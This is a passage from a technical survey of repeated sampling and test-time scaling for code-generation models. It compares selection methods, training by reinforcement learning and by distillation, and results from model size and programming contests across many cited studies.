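With S∗, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 42.7%, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4o mini with one sample. The lead is about nine problems from a single run, so it could be chance. GPT-4o mini selected the programs when Li, Cao and colleagues compared selectors. If it also did so here, it contributed to the smaller model's score. When both models used S∗, GPT-4o mini scored almost 19 points higher.

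The smallest models gained the most in log-odds. This is consistent with the weak-test limit, which applies only to selection, because the gain also comes from sampling and revision.

Li, Cao and colleagues also compared S∗ on CodeContests with an oracle choosing from the same programs. With the 7-billion-parameter model, S∗ returned a correct program for 10.9% of the problems and the oracle for 12.1%. The figures were 21.8% and 29.7% with the 32-billion model, and 48.5% and 58.2% with OpenAI's o1-mini. The gap was smallest with the 7-billion model, but that model produced a correct program for only about 20 of the 165 problems.

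The targeted inputs contributed a modest part of the total gain. In a comparison of four models with eight revised samples each, choosing by visible tests alone gave an average score of 53.8%. Adding model-written tests gave 55.3%, a judge model 55.7% and the targeted inputs 57.5%. The paper reports 53.1% for model-written tests and concludes that they did not help, but its scores for the four models average 55.3%.

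### When more samples make the choice worse

A vote can become less accurate as the number of samples grows. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a problem are correct and 40% give the same wrong answer. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote among a thousand samples almost always returns the wrong answer, even though the correct one is almost certainly among them.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, proved that as the number of samples grows, the success rate of voting approaches the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500, that share was 45%, and voting had nearly reached it by 64 samples. With 256 samples, at least one answer was correct for 88% of the problems. Even when the correct answer is the most common, voting needs many samples to find it if its lead is small. Huang,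 Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-Time Scaling Paradigms*, showed that the number needed grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the lead in probability over the next answer. For best-of-n, which returns the highest-scored answer, it grows as 1/Δ.

Bay and Yearick measured results only on mathematics. Their theorem also applies to code if programs that behave the same way are counted as one answer, but their percentages do not carry over, because programs can fail in many more ways than short numerical answers. They assume that when code has a test suite, a checker can identify the correct sample, which would remove the limit on voting. With a weak test suite, the limit derived above still applies.

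In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that when there were no visible tests, program selection on LiveCodeBench could get worse with more candidates. This happened both with a reward model and with tests written by a model not trained to write them.

### Training a model to write tests

To address this, Xu and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to write both programs and tests, using reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewarded a test if a known correct solution passed it. The second also required a particular wrong program to fail it. The wrong programs came from the model's own recent attempts, so the model learned to catch its current mistakes. To choose among programs, the model writes one test for each, runs every program on all the tests and returns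 the program that passes the most.

They also derived a bound on the error. If at least one of N programs is correct, the chance of returning a wrong one is at most

(N − 1)·exp(−K(δ − α)²/2),

where K is the number of tests and α the share with a wrong expected output. The other quantity, δ, is the chance that a test is valid and exposes the wrong program that is hardest to catch. More tests help only if δ is larger than α. The bound is loose at the size of their main experiment. With 32 programs, 32 tests and a difference of 0.5 between δ and α, it allows an error rate of 57%. With 128 tests, it falls to a few in a million, provided that the tests are independent.

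The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results with 16 samples on TACO, a set of contest problems, and 32 on LiveCodeBench.

| Benchmark and model | pass@1 | Chosen by own tests | Chosen by visible and own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO, before training | 14.4% | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| TACO, after training | 24.1% | 35.4% | 39.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, before training | 28.6% | 43.0% | 46.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, after training | 37.0% | 48.8% | 54.8% |

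After training, the gain from choosing programs with the model's own tests rose from 4 points to 11 on TACO but fell from 14 to 12 on LiveCodeBench. The higher final score on LiveCodeBench therefore came from better programs, at least when no visible tests were available. Before training, choosing with visible tests alone reached 46.0% on LiveCodeBench, and adding the model's own tests barely improved that score.

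A control experiment gives the best evidence that learning to write tests matters. Xu and colleagues trained another copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model only to write programs. Its pass@1 on TACO was close to that of the copy trained jointly on programs and tests (11.2% against 12.3%), but choosing by its own tests added less than 1 point, compared with 8 points for the jointly trained copy. The jointly trained model even outperformed a 14-billion-parameter model without this training when both chose by their own tests. Better selection can therefore provide some of the advantage of a larger model without an increase in size.

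### Reading a pass@k curve

A pass@k curve predicts the pass rate a user will get if the user's own tests are nearly as good as the benchmark's hidden tests, or if k is small. Iyengar proved that when the user's tests accept every correct program and accept an incorrect one with probability f, the user's pass rate is at most k·f below pass@k. With ten samples and f = 0.1%, the gap is at most 1 percentage point.

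Beyond about 1/f samples, the curve is only an upper bound. Problems that a model first solves after k samples mostly have solve probabilities near 1/k. Once 1/k is below f, a program that passes the user's tests is more likely to be wrong than right. The limit is about 50 samples for f = 2% and four for f = 25%.

On CodeContests, the visible tests rarely accepted wrong programs from Llama 3 and Gemma models. In Iyengar's experiments, the delivered pass rate rose from 2.9% to 15.3% as the compute budget per problem grew from the equivalent of 4 samples from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to the equivalent of 256. But with very many samples, accepting even a small share of wrong programs can spoil the results. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, Gemma-2B solved ten problems, and only about 280 of its 100,000 programs for those problems were correct. If visible tests accepted 1%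 of the wrong programs, about 1,000 wrong ones would pass along with the 280 correct ones.

When no tests are available to choose among the samples, a pass@k curve is a poor guide to how often the chosen program will be correct. To estimate that, a user needs results measured with a particular selection method at the same number of samples.

A small model that matches a large model's pass@k by drawing more samples can still return wrong programs more often. Suppose a large model solves a problem 50% of the time and a small one 5% of the time. One sample from the large model and 14 from the small model both have about a 50% chance of including a correct program. If a wrong program has a 2% chance of passing the tests (f = 2%), the small model returns a correct program 46% of the time and a wrong one that passed the tests 17% of the time. The large model returns a correct program 50% of the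 time and a wrong one that passed the tests 1% of the time.

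## Gains from training at a fixed model size

Two models of the same size can have very different pass rates with the same number of samples because of differences in training. Researchers measure this effect by holding size and the number of samples fixed and changing only the training data or method. The results matter for any comparison between sizes, because if better training raises a model's pass rate as much as a fivefold increase in parameters would, size may explain little of the gap between a small old model and a large new one.

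### Training data

Chen and colleagues compared Codex with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a general text collection that is about 8% code. GPT-J solved 11.6% of HumanEval with one sample and 27.7% with a hundred. The Codex model with 300 million parameters, a twentieth of GPT-J's size, did somewhat better, at 13.2% and 36.3%, though Chen and colleagues called the two roughly equivalent. By interpolation in log-odds between the Codex models, a Codex model would need about 210 million parameters to match GPT-J at one sample and about 145 million at a hundred. Training on code therefore reduced the model size needed to match GPT-J by a factor of roughly 30 to 40.

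Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the Codex models on problems in the same form as HumanEval's, each a description of a single function followed by correct code. About 10,000 came from contest and interview-practice sites. For another 40,000, the team ran the test suites of open-source projects, recorded the inputs and outputs of each function, and turned those into unit tests. The team then sampled a hundred solutions to each problem from the largest Codex model. If none was correct, they dropped the problem as too vague or too hard.

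This fine-tuning raised the pass rate by an average of 6.5 percentage points at one sample and 15.1 at a hundred. The 12-billion-parameter model rose from 28.8% to 37.7% at one sample, a gain of 0.40 in log-odds, which is about what a fivefold increase in size would add at the top of the Codex family. The same model gained only 5 points at a hundred samples, so the smaller models must have averaged more than 15.1. Chen and colleagues estimate that, across the family, fine-tuned models need one or two orders of magnitude fewer parameters to reach the same pass rate.

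Without enough relevant training data, adding parameters or samples may not help. In Brown and colleagues' experiment on CodeContests, no Pythia model up to 12 billion parameters solved any problems, while Gemma-2B, a sixth of that size, solved ten. Zero correct programs in 1.4 million attempts implies an average solve probability below about two in a million, roughly a hundredth of Gemma-2B's. Pythia, like GPT-J, was trained on the Pile. Gemma was trained on different text and far more of it, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of data from that of the amount.

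Among more recent models the effect is smaller but still large. On AutoCodeBench, Seed-Coder-8B, released in 2025, scored 32.3%. DeepSeek-Coder, from 2023, scored 28.5% with 33 billion parameters and 20.5% with 6.7 billion. Judging by how DeepSeek-Coder's score rises with size, the smaller version would need to be about eight times larger to match Seed-Coder. Specializing in code helps too. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 35.8% and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B scored 34.3%. The 1.5-point difference could be chance, but even a tie would mean that training on code made up for having less than half as many parameters.

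Fine-tuning on the wrong subject can leave a model much worse at coding than others of its size. *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists LiveCodeBench scores for several 14-billion-parameter models built on Qwen2.5. One fine-tuned only on mathematics scored 19.3%, while the best scored 61.1%.

### Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

The model that scored 61.1% went through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts instead of from existing solutions. The most common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For code it works like this:

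1. The model draws a group of programs for one problem, usually 8 or 16.
2. Software runs the tests and gives each program a reward of 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise.
3. Each program's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 2 of 8 programs pass, the average is 0.25 and the advantages are about +1.7 for those two and −0.6 for the other six.
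4. A training step makes the tokens of programs with a positive advantage more probable and those of the others less probable.
5. The updated model draws new programs for other problems, and the cycle repeats.

If every program in a group fails, or every one passes, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) calculates that this happens in 43% of groups of 8 when the solve probability is 0.1, and in 66% when it is 0.05. The same formula gives over 99% at 0.001. A model trained with plain pass-or-fail rewards therefore learns almost nothing from the problems that determine its pass rate at large k.

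Mehta and colleagues instead rewarded the model for the share of requested checks its work passed, and gave no reward if it broke anything that had worked before. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters (32 billion active), on 1,700 software tasks. Pass@1 rose on all six benchmarks they tried. It went from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing projects. Each score for the trained model comes from a single run, and the researchers' employer, Surge AI, built the training tasks. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports a similar rise for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, from about 32% to 42%, although the second figure is the highest score during training.

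Chen, Yang and colleagues trained models of two sizes with the same recipe, so the gain from training can be compared directly with the gain from size. The starting models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and they scored 37.6% and 53.1% on LiveCodeBench. Reinforcement learning, first on mathematics and then mainly on code, raised the smaller model to 51.8%, almost the larger model's starting score. Nearly half of that gain came from training on the mathematics problems alone. The larger model improved less, to 61.1%, so the gap between the two shrank from 0.63 to 0.38 in log-odds. The gap between the two Qwen3 sizes in *CodeScaler* also narrowed after reinforcement learning.

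### The crossing at large k

All of these gains are in pass rates with one sample per problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, examined whether the gains remain when each model gets many samples. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and sampling settings and up to 1,024 samples per problem.

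Yue and colleagues also compared two trained code models with the models they started from. CodeR1-Zero started from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and was trained on 12,000 contest problems. They tested this pair on 279 LiveCodeBench problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. DeepCoder-14B started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and they tested that pair only on LiveCodeBench. As in their mathematics results, the trained model was ahead at small k, but the starting model overtook it at large k. The paper plots the code curves but does not state where they cross.

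As training progressed, pass@1 on held-out mathematics competition problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

Yue and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on solutions the model could already reach, and teaches it no new ones. This can make the trained model better than the original with one sample but worse with many. Suppose the original model solves half the problems on a benchmark with probability 0.3 per sample and the other half with probability 0.01. Training raises the first probability to 0.8 and lowers the second to 0.0001. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 40%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%, because the model now rarely solves problems in the second group even in 256 attempts.

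In Codex and Llama 3, increasing model size roughly shifts the pass-rate curve sideways, and a sideways shift cannot make two curves cross. If the crossing is real, reinforcement learning and extra parameters change the solve probabilities in different ways, even where they raise the one-sample pass rate by the same number of points.

Two further results support the inference. The starting model assigned the trained model's answers a high probability, as high as that of its own more typical answers, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two mathematics problems. The two models also solved mostly the same problems. In a published list covering about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. Both solved 19 of these, the starting model alone solved four, and the trained model alone solved one. A four-to-one split could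 easily be chance, so this list is better evidence of overlap than of lost ability on code.

### How solid the crossing is

Yang (2026) points out in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that crossing curves can be a statistical accident. Estimates at neighboring values of k are not independent, so if one is too low by chance, the next hundred probably are too. Yang's criterion for a real crossover requires strong evidence both that the trained model is ahead at some small k and that it is behind at some larger k. Of nine public models tested on mathematics with the usual limits on answer length, one narrowly met the criterion, but it no longer did after a correction for multiple tests.

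Answer length can create or hide a crossing. Yang tested two 1.5-billion-parameter models on the 542 problems of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, reinforcement learning improved pass@1, with no supported crossing. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, both trained models did worse than their starting model at every k up to 64. The shorter limit cut off 61% to 82% of the trained models' answers and 50% of the starting model's. Yue and colleagues allowed at least 16,000 tokens, so cut-off answers are a less likely explanation of their code results.

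In mathematics, training can reduce the number of problems a model solves over many samples, at least for small models. Yang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four versions of GRPO and measured pass@k up to 4,096 samples on 3,000 new problems. The version with groups of 8 raised pass@1 by 23 points. All four versions fell behind the starting model at around 200 samples and stayed behind, although only one met the strict criterion. At 4,096 samples they trailed by 10 to 17 problems, or about half a percentage point. A user who draws fewer than a hundred samples would be better off with the trained model.

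Yang also examined which problems caused the loss. No single formula fits how training changed the solve probabilities. A starting model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts, but after training it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. One proposed formula is that training turns a small solve probability p into something like C·p^β, with β above 1, which would make the hardest problems harder still. If the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1), the share of problems with a new probability below q would be proportional to q^(b/β). The exponent of the sampling curve would then fall from b to b/β, and with enough samples the trained model would fall behind the starting model.

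Training made hard problems easier on average. The entire drop in pass rate at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the starting model solved at least once and the trained model never solved. On most of these, the trained model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, problems that the starting model was equally likely to solve also had different pass rates after training, but the detailed study of wrong answers covered only mathematics.

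### Longer training, better tests and new tasks

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models they tested had too little training. Chen, Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for longer, in several stages, and drew 1,024 samples for each of a set of recent LiveCodeBench problems. The trained model's pass rate stayed about 10 points above the starting model's at every k. This is the strongest evidence on code against the claim that starting models generally overtake trained ones as k grows.

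Length of training may not be the reason, though. ProRL is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers trained for an unusually long time to test this idea. It was one of the two models in Yang's code test, where it did not fall behind its starting model. But on 1,060 new mathematics problems, with a generous limit of 32,000 tokens, it fell behind somewhere between 12 and 63 samples.

Weak training tests, rather than reinforcement learning itself, could also explain part of the loss at large k in DeepCoder, one of the two code models that Yue and colleagues examined. A wrong program that passes weak tests earns the same reward as a correct one, so Chen, Yang and colleagues discarded problems with such tests. When they put these problems back, accuracy on new problems dropped suddenly partway through training. Some of the weak tests came from DeepCoder's training set, but no one has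 retrained DeepCoder with better tests to see whether its loss shrinks.

Some tasks seem to require skills that the starting model lacks. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a small programming language for sorting colored tapes, so that no model could have seen solutions to its puzzles. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test problems, even with 128 samples per problem. Training with pass-or-fail rewards failed, as expected when every sample in a group fails. The team then started with partial credit for each test passed and switched to pass-or-fail rewards later. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved less than 1% of the problems. Its pass rate then climbed steeply, and it eventually solved all of them.

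The rise from zero to 100% is hard to explain if training only made the model more likely to produce solutions it already produced at a practical rate. But 128 failures on each of 100 problems show only that the average solve probability was below about 0.02%. The training and test puzzles also came from the same narrow family, and in wider experiments Sun and colleagues found that skills carried over poorly to problems that needed a different kind of solution.

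Training may also affect agents differently from models that write a program in one go. On tool-use tasks, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the trained and untrained agents were almost tied at one run, and that the trained agent's lead grew with the number of runs. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead as the number of runs grew, on four tasks that included contest programming with up to ten turns of feedback.

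On that programming task, reinforcement learning raised the pass@8 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 48.3% to 59.0%. But with only a quarter of the turns, it lowered pass@8 from 34.0% to 29.2%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to better recovery from mistakes. When both versions continued from the same faulty state, the trained one succeeded 38.5% of the time and the untrained one 22.9%. A model that writes one program per sample and sees no feedback has no chance to recover, which may explain why agents show no crossing.

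### Lucky passes

The starting model's successes at large k might also be partly luck, though luck explains little on the mathematics problems that Yue and colleagues checked. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the starting model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25.

Incomplete unit tests accept some programs that are only nearly right, so their claim that guesswork almost never passes every test is too optimistic for code. If a model cannot solve a problem but 0.5% of its wrong programs pass, there is a 72% chance that at least one of 256 samples will pass. These false passes probably favor the starting model because its errors are more varied. In Yang's mathematics runs, GRPO cut the average number of different answers per problem from 18 to about 4.

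The larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. Regrading the stored programs with even larger ones would show how much of the crossing on code is real.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model on a larger one's answers. Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a clearly higher pass@k than its base model at every k. They conclude that distillation can teach a small model solutions it would not have found on its own.

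Yang's controlled runs gave a similar result, though the model there imitated reference solutions instead of a larger model's reasoning. That training raised pass@1 by 12 points, half as much as GRPO did. But at 4,096 samples, the imitating model still solved 24 more of the 3,000 problems than the starting model. Fine-tuning Codex on correct solutions also raised its pass rate at both one and 100 samples. A developer who expects users to draw many samples and has good tests to choose among them may therefore prefer imitation, even if reinforcement learning gives a better pass@1.

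The most direct comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning on code is the Qwen3 team's experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, where distillation scored about 7 points higher on LiveCodeBench. Chen, Yang and colleagues report that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-Nemotron had also found distillation better for small and mid-sized models. A likely reason is that a small model more often fails every attempt in a group and learns nothing from that group, while it can learn from a teacher's solution however rarely it succeeds on its own.

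Distillation and reinforcement learning also work in sequence. The table compares the *AceReason-Nemotron* models, which had both in that order, with OpenCodeReasoning models, which had only distillation but more of it on code. The two columns for each model size cover older and newer LiveCodeBench problems.

| Training | 7 billion, older | 7 billion, newer | 14 billion, older | 14 billion, newer |
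|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on code | 51.3% | 46.1% | 59.4% | 54.1% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 51.8% | 44.1% | 61.1% | 54.9% |

The differences are at most 2 points. Chen, Yang and colleagues see a higher ceiling for reinforcement learning at 14 billion parameters and above, but leads of 1.7 and 0.8 points are weak evidence for this.

Distillation also complicates the idea of a fixed size. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 owes part of its score to that model, which has 671 billion parameters. Users pay to run only the small model, but someone had to train the large one first.

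### Size curves through models of different dates

Charts of pass rate against model size often include whatever models were available, from several developers and years, so a line through the points mixes the effect of size with that of training. In the table, the lines between pairs of models deliberately mix the two effects, using AutoCodeBench scores.

| Smaller model | Larger model | Gain in log-odds per tenfold increase in size |
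|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion | DeepSeek-Coder, 33 billion | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | DeepSeek-Coder, 33 billion | 0.5 |
| Seed-Coder, 8 billion | DeepSeek-Coder, 33 billion | −0.3 |

The line from the older small model to the newer large one is steeper than the line within either family. The line from a newer small model to an older large one is flatter than both, and when the small model is Seed-Coder, increasing size appears to lower the pass rate.

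A chart of pass rates against model size exaggerates the effect of size when the larger models are also newer. Suppose that size and training progress add up in log-odds, that better training adds g per year, and that models ten times larger are on average d years newer. A line that ignores dates is then too steep by g·d per tenfold increase in size. With g = 0.5 and d = 1, a true slope of 0.6 would look like 1.1. Strong, recent small models push the error the other way.

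Comparing sizes within one family removes most of this error, provided that all the models are at the same stage of training.

The correction for training also depends on k, the number of samples. Reinforcement learning can add 20 points to the pass rate at one sample and nothing at several hundred, so a newer model may score far above an old size curve for pass@1 but close to it for pass@256. A correction estimated from pass@1 scores will therefore not apply to large numbers of samples.

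## Programming contests and software repair at high sample counts

Contest systems and coding agents face a stricter test of repeated sampling than pass@k. Contests limit the number of submissions and project maintainers want one patch, so a system scores lower if it chooses a wrong sample over a correct one. These scores are also harder to interpret, because developers of new systems usually change the model, the number of samples, the length of reasoning and the selection method together.

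### A million programs for ten submissions

AlphaCode, DeepMind's contest system from 2022, generated up to a million programs per problem and submitted at most ten. To make the programs differ, Li and colleagues had the model write half in Python and half in C++, and put random topic tags and a random difficulty rating in each prompt. The system then ran every program on the example tests in the problem text. This removed about 99% of them, but tens of thousands could remain. A second model wrote more test inputs, and the system grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on these inputs and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest.

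In ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3% of participants. Without the limit of ten submissions, it reached the top 48.8% but made 28.8 submissions per solved problem, compared with 2.4 under the limit.

The table shows how the solve rate on the CodeContests validation set grew with the number of samples and with model size. Every result uses ten submissions. The last two columns give the average gain per tenfold increase in samples.

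| Parameters | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | Points per tenfold | Log-odds per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% | 24.2% | 3.9 | 0.27 |
| 9 billion | 16.9% | 22.6% | 27.1% | 30.1% | 4.4 | 0.25 |
| 41 billion | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% | 5.0 | 0.28 |
| 41 billion, with grouping | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% | 4.4 | 0.22 |

Li and colleagues concluded that better models gain more from each tenfold increase in samples. This is true in percentage points, but in log-odds the three model sizes gain about the same amount. At every number of samples, the 41-billion-parameter model's odds of solving a problem are 1.4 to 1.5 times those of the 1-billion-parameter model.

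Although the gap in log-odds is constant, the smallest model needs a growing multiple of the largest model's samples to match it, because all the curves flatten as samples increase. It needs about 8 times as many samples to match the largest model's result at 1,000 samples, and about 77 times as many to match the result at 10,000. One sample from the largest model takes roughly as many operations as 37 from the smallest, so the smallest model needs less compute to reach the lower solve rate but more to reach the higher one. Part of the flattening comes from the submission limit, since the pass@k curves, which have no such limit, flatten less.

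The 9-billion-parameter model performs almost as well as the largest one. It needs at most about twice as many samples to match it, and each sample takes around a fifth of the compute. However, Li and colleagues stopped training the largest model early for lack of resources, at 24 tokens per parameter compared with 144 for the 9-billion model. The validation set also has only 117 problems, and the two models' scores never differ by more than two problems.

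Grouping the programs by behavior helped about as much as drawing ten times as many samples. With grouping, the largest model solved 31.8% of the problems from 100,000 samples, the same share as from a million without grouping. Even so, selection and search both had much room for improvement. With a million samples, this model wrote at least one program that passed the example tests for 92% of the problems, nearly three times as many as it solved.

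Li and colleagues also improved the 1-billion-parameter model's training and prompts, which added 0.68 to its log-odds at 1,000 samples but only 0.27 at a million. Going from 1 to 41 billion parameters added 0.36 at 1,000 samples and 0.38 at a million. Extra samples therefore made up for some of the weaker training but for none of the smaller size. They also reduced the advantage of pretraining on code. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on code beat one pretrained on general text 12.4% to 9.7% at 1,000 samples, but only 21.5% to 21.2% at 100,000.

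### Hand-built selection and longer training

AlphaCode 2, its 2023 successor, again drew up to a million samples and did better than 85% of Codeforces participants. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares this approach with a model that needed far fewer samples, reporting both systems' results on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The IOI has six problems worth 100 points each, divided into subtasks that earn partial credit, and allows 50 submissions per problem.

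The first system, o1-ioi, was a version of the reasoning model o1 with extra reinforcement learning on programming. It competed live and had ten hours to solve the six problems. OpenAI sampled 10,000 programs for each subtask and grouped them by their outputs on 256 inputs the model had generated. It then ranked the groups with a formula that combined a learned score, the public tests and the generated tests, using weights tuned on earlier years' problems.

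The second was a version of o3, a later model trained with much more reinforcement learning. OpenAI afterward tested it on the same problems, giving it each problem whole and sampling only 1,024 programs per problem. OpenAI submitted the 50 programs that had taken the most compute to generate, instead of using the ranking formula.

| System and submissions | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|
| o1-ioi, 50 random programs per problem | 156 |
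| o1-ioi, 50 selected programs per problem | 213 |
| o1-ioi, 10,000 programs per problem | 362 |
| o3, 50 programs per problem | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. The hand-built selection earned o1-ioi 57 points more than random choice, but it missed another 149 that were available in the samples. Better selection alone could not have matched o3's score, because o3 scored higher with 50 submissions than o1-ioi did with 10,000.

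o3 did some of the selector's work while producing each sample. When a solution was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs and compared the results. OpenAI reports that o3 learned to do this through reinforcement learning, without being programmed to. Sample counts for o3 and AlphaCode are therefore not directly comparable, because each AlphaCode sample was one program written without running any code. OpenAI published neither parameter counts nor the number of tokens per sample, so o3 may have used more compute than AlphaCode even with fewer samples.

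OpenAI's ratings on simulated Codeforces contests separate some of the steps.

| System | Codeforces rating | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reasoning training | 808 | |
| o1-preview | 1258 | +450 |
| o1 | 1673 | +415 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 1807 | +134 |
| o1-ioi, public tests as a filter | 2092 | +285 |
| o1-ioi, full selection | 2214 | +122 |
| o3 | 2724 | +510 |

Selection raised o1-ioi's rating by 407 points, mostly by discarding programs that failed the public tests. Reasoning training raised the rating by 865 points from GPT-4o to o1, and o3 scored 510 points higher than the best version of o1-ioi. Training improved these models more than selection did, although it is unclear from the ratings how much of that improvement came from longer reasoning or from a change in model size.

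### An open system at the 2025 olympiad

OpenAI also took part in the 2025 IOI, where it reported 533 points, equivalent to sixth place among the human contestants, without disclosing its method. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, tried to reach gold on the same problems with models that anyone can download. Their system, GenCluster, works as follows:

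1. The model writes up to 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks.
2. It also writes programs that generate test inputs and others that check whether an input is legal. The system keeps 100 inputs per subtask and groups the solutions by their outputs.
3. The solution with the longest reasoning represents its group in a tournament. Each group plays ten matches against randomly chosen groups, and the model itself picks the winner of each.
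4. The system submits solutions from the groups with the most wins, beginning with the hardest subtask, until it has used the 50 submissions for that problem.

With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the score rose from 332 points at 50 programs per subtask to 447 at 5,000. That was enough for gold and ten points above the best silver medalist. The top score comes from a single run, so a repeat could fall short of gold.

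More samples helped only because selection was good. When Samadi and colleagues submitted 50 random programs from the full 5,000, they scored 300, less than the system scored with 50 programs per subtask. Ranking groups by size, which had worked for AlphaCode, also scored 300. On problems this hard, correct programs are so rare that the largest group is usually wrong.

Choosing the programs with the longest reasoning scored only 277 points, although OpenAI had used nearly the same rule with o3. The rule may suit o3 better, or o3's samples may have been so good that almost any rule would have worked. Reasoning length was more useful in GenCluster for choosing which program represented each group in the tournament. Choosing that program at random instead lowered the score from 447 to 406.

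Samadi and colleagues compared four open models, assuming unlimited submissions, and model size didn't explain which did best. The larger gpt-oss model scored far above gpt-oss-20b, but also far above two bigger models, DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The Qwen3 model beat gpt-oss-20b with few samples but gained less as the number of samples grew. Both gpt-oss models kept improving as the limit on reasoning rose to 120,000 tokens, whereas Qwen3 stopped improving at about 48,000. With short reasoning, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 did better than the gpt-oss models, so comparing sizes at a single reasoning length could have produced a different ranking.

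Generating the solutions for the gold-medal result took about 7.3 billion tokens, or about 37,000 per program. The tournament to choose among the programs took another 7.3 billion.

### University contests and parallel reasoning

The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at that year's finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university teams. The best human team solved 11, and Google's Gemini also reached gold-medal level. Google DeepMind (2025) describes using several agents at the contest that each propose a solution, run code and tests, and then improve their work using all the attempts. These attempts are not independent samples in the sense of pass@k, and neither company disclosed enough to separate the effect of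 extra attempts from that of a better model.

Google sells a similar technique as Deep Think. InfoQ (2025) describes the 2.5 version as trained with reinforcement learning to explore several hypotheses at once. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google reports a Codeforces rating of 3,455 for the updated mode. A table in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering* lists the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 2,512.

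A lead of 943 points corresponds to odds of more than 200 to 1 in a head-to-head contest. Parallel reasoning may not account for the whole lead. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* labels the stronger system version 3.1 and the weaker one version 3, so the underlying model may also have improved.

### Many attempts at one patch

The largest published gain from repeated attempts in software repair assumes oracle selection. Brown and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 times on each issue in SWE-bench Lite, using the open-source agent framework Moatless Tools. The share of issues with at least one passing patch rose from 15.9% to 56%, a gain of 1.9 in log-odds. The best single-attempt system at that point in 2024 solved 43%, using a mixture of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

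Someone with only a bug report, and no tests for the fix, must choose a patch some other way. Several groups have since measured how much of the gain from repeated sampling remains in that case, using agents with about 30 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified.

| System | One attempt | With selection or guidance | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-World, 32 billion | 55.0% | 68.2% | 13.2 | 0.56 |
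| SWE-Master, 32 billion | 61.4% | 70.8% | 9.4 | 0.42 |
| SWE-TRACE, 30 billion | 63.5% | 71.2% | 7.7 | 0.35 |

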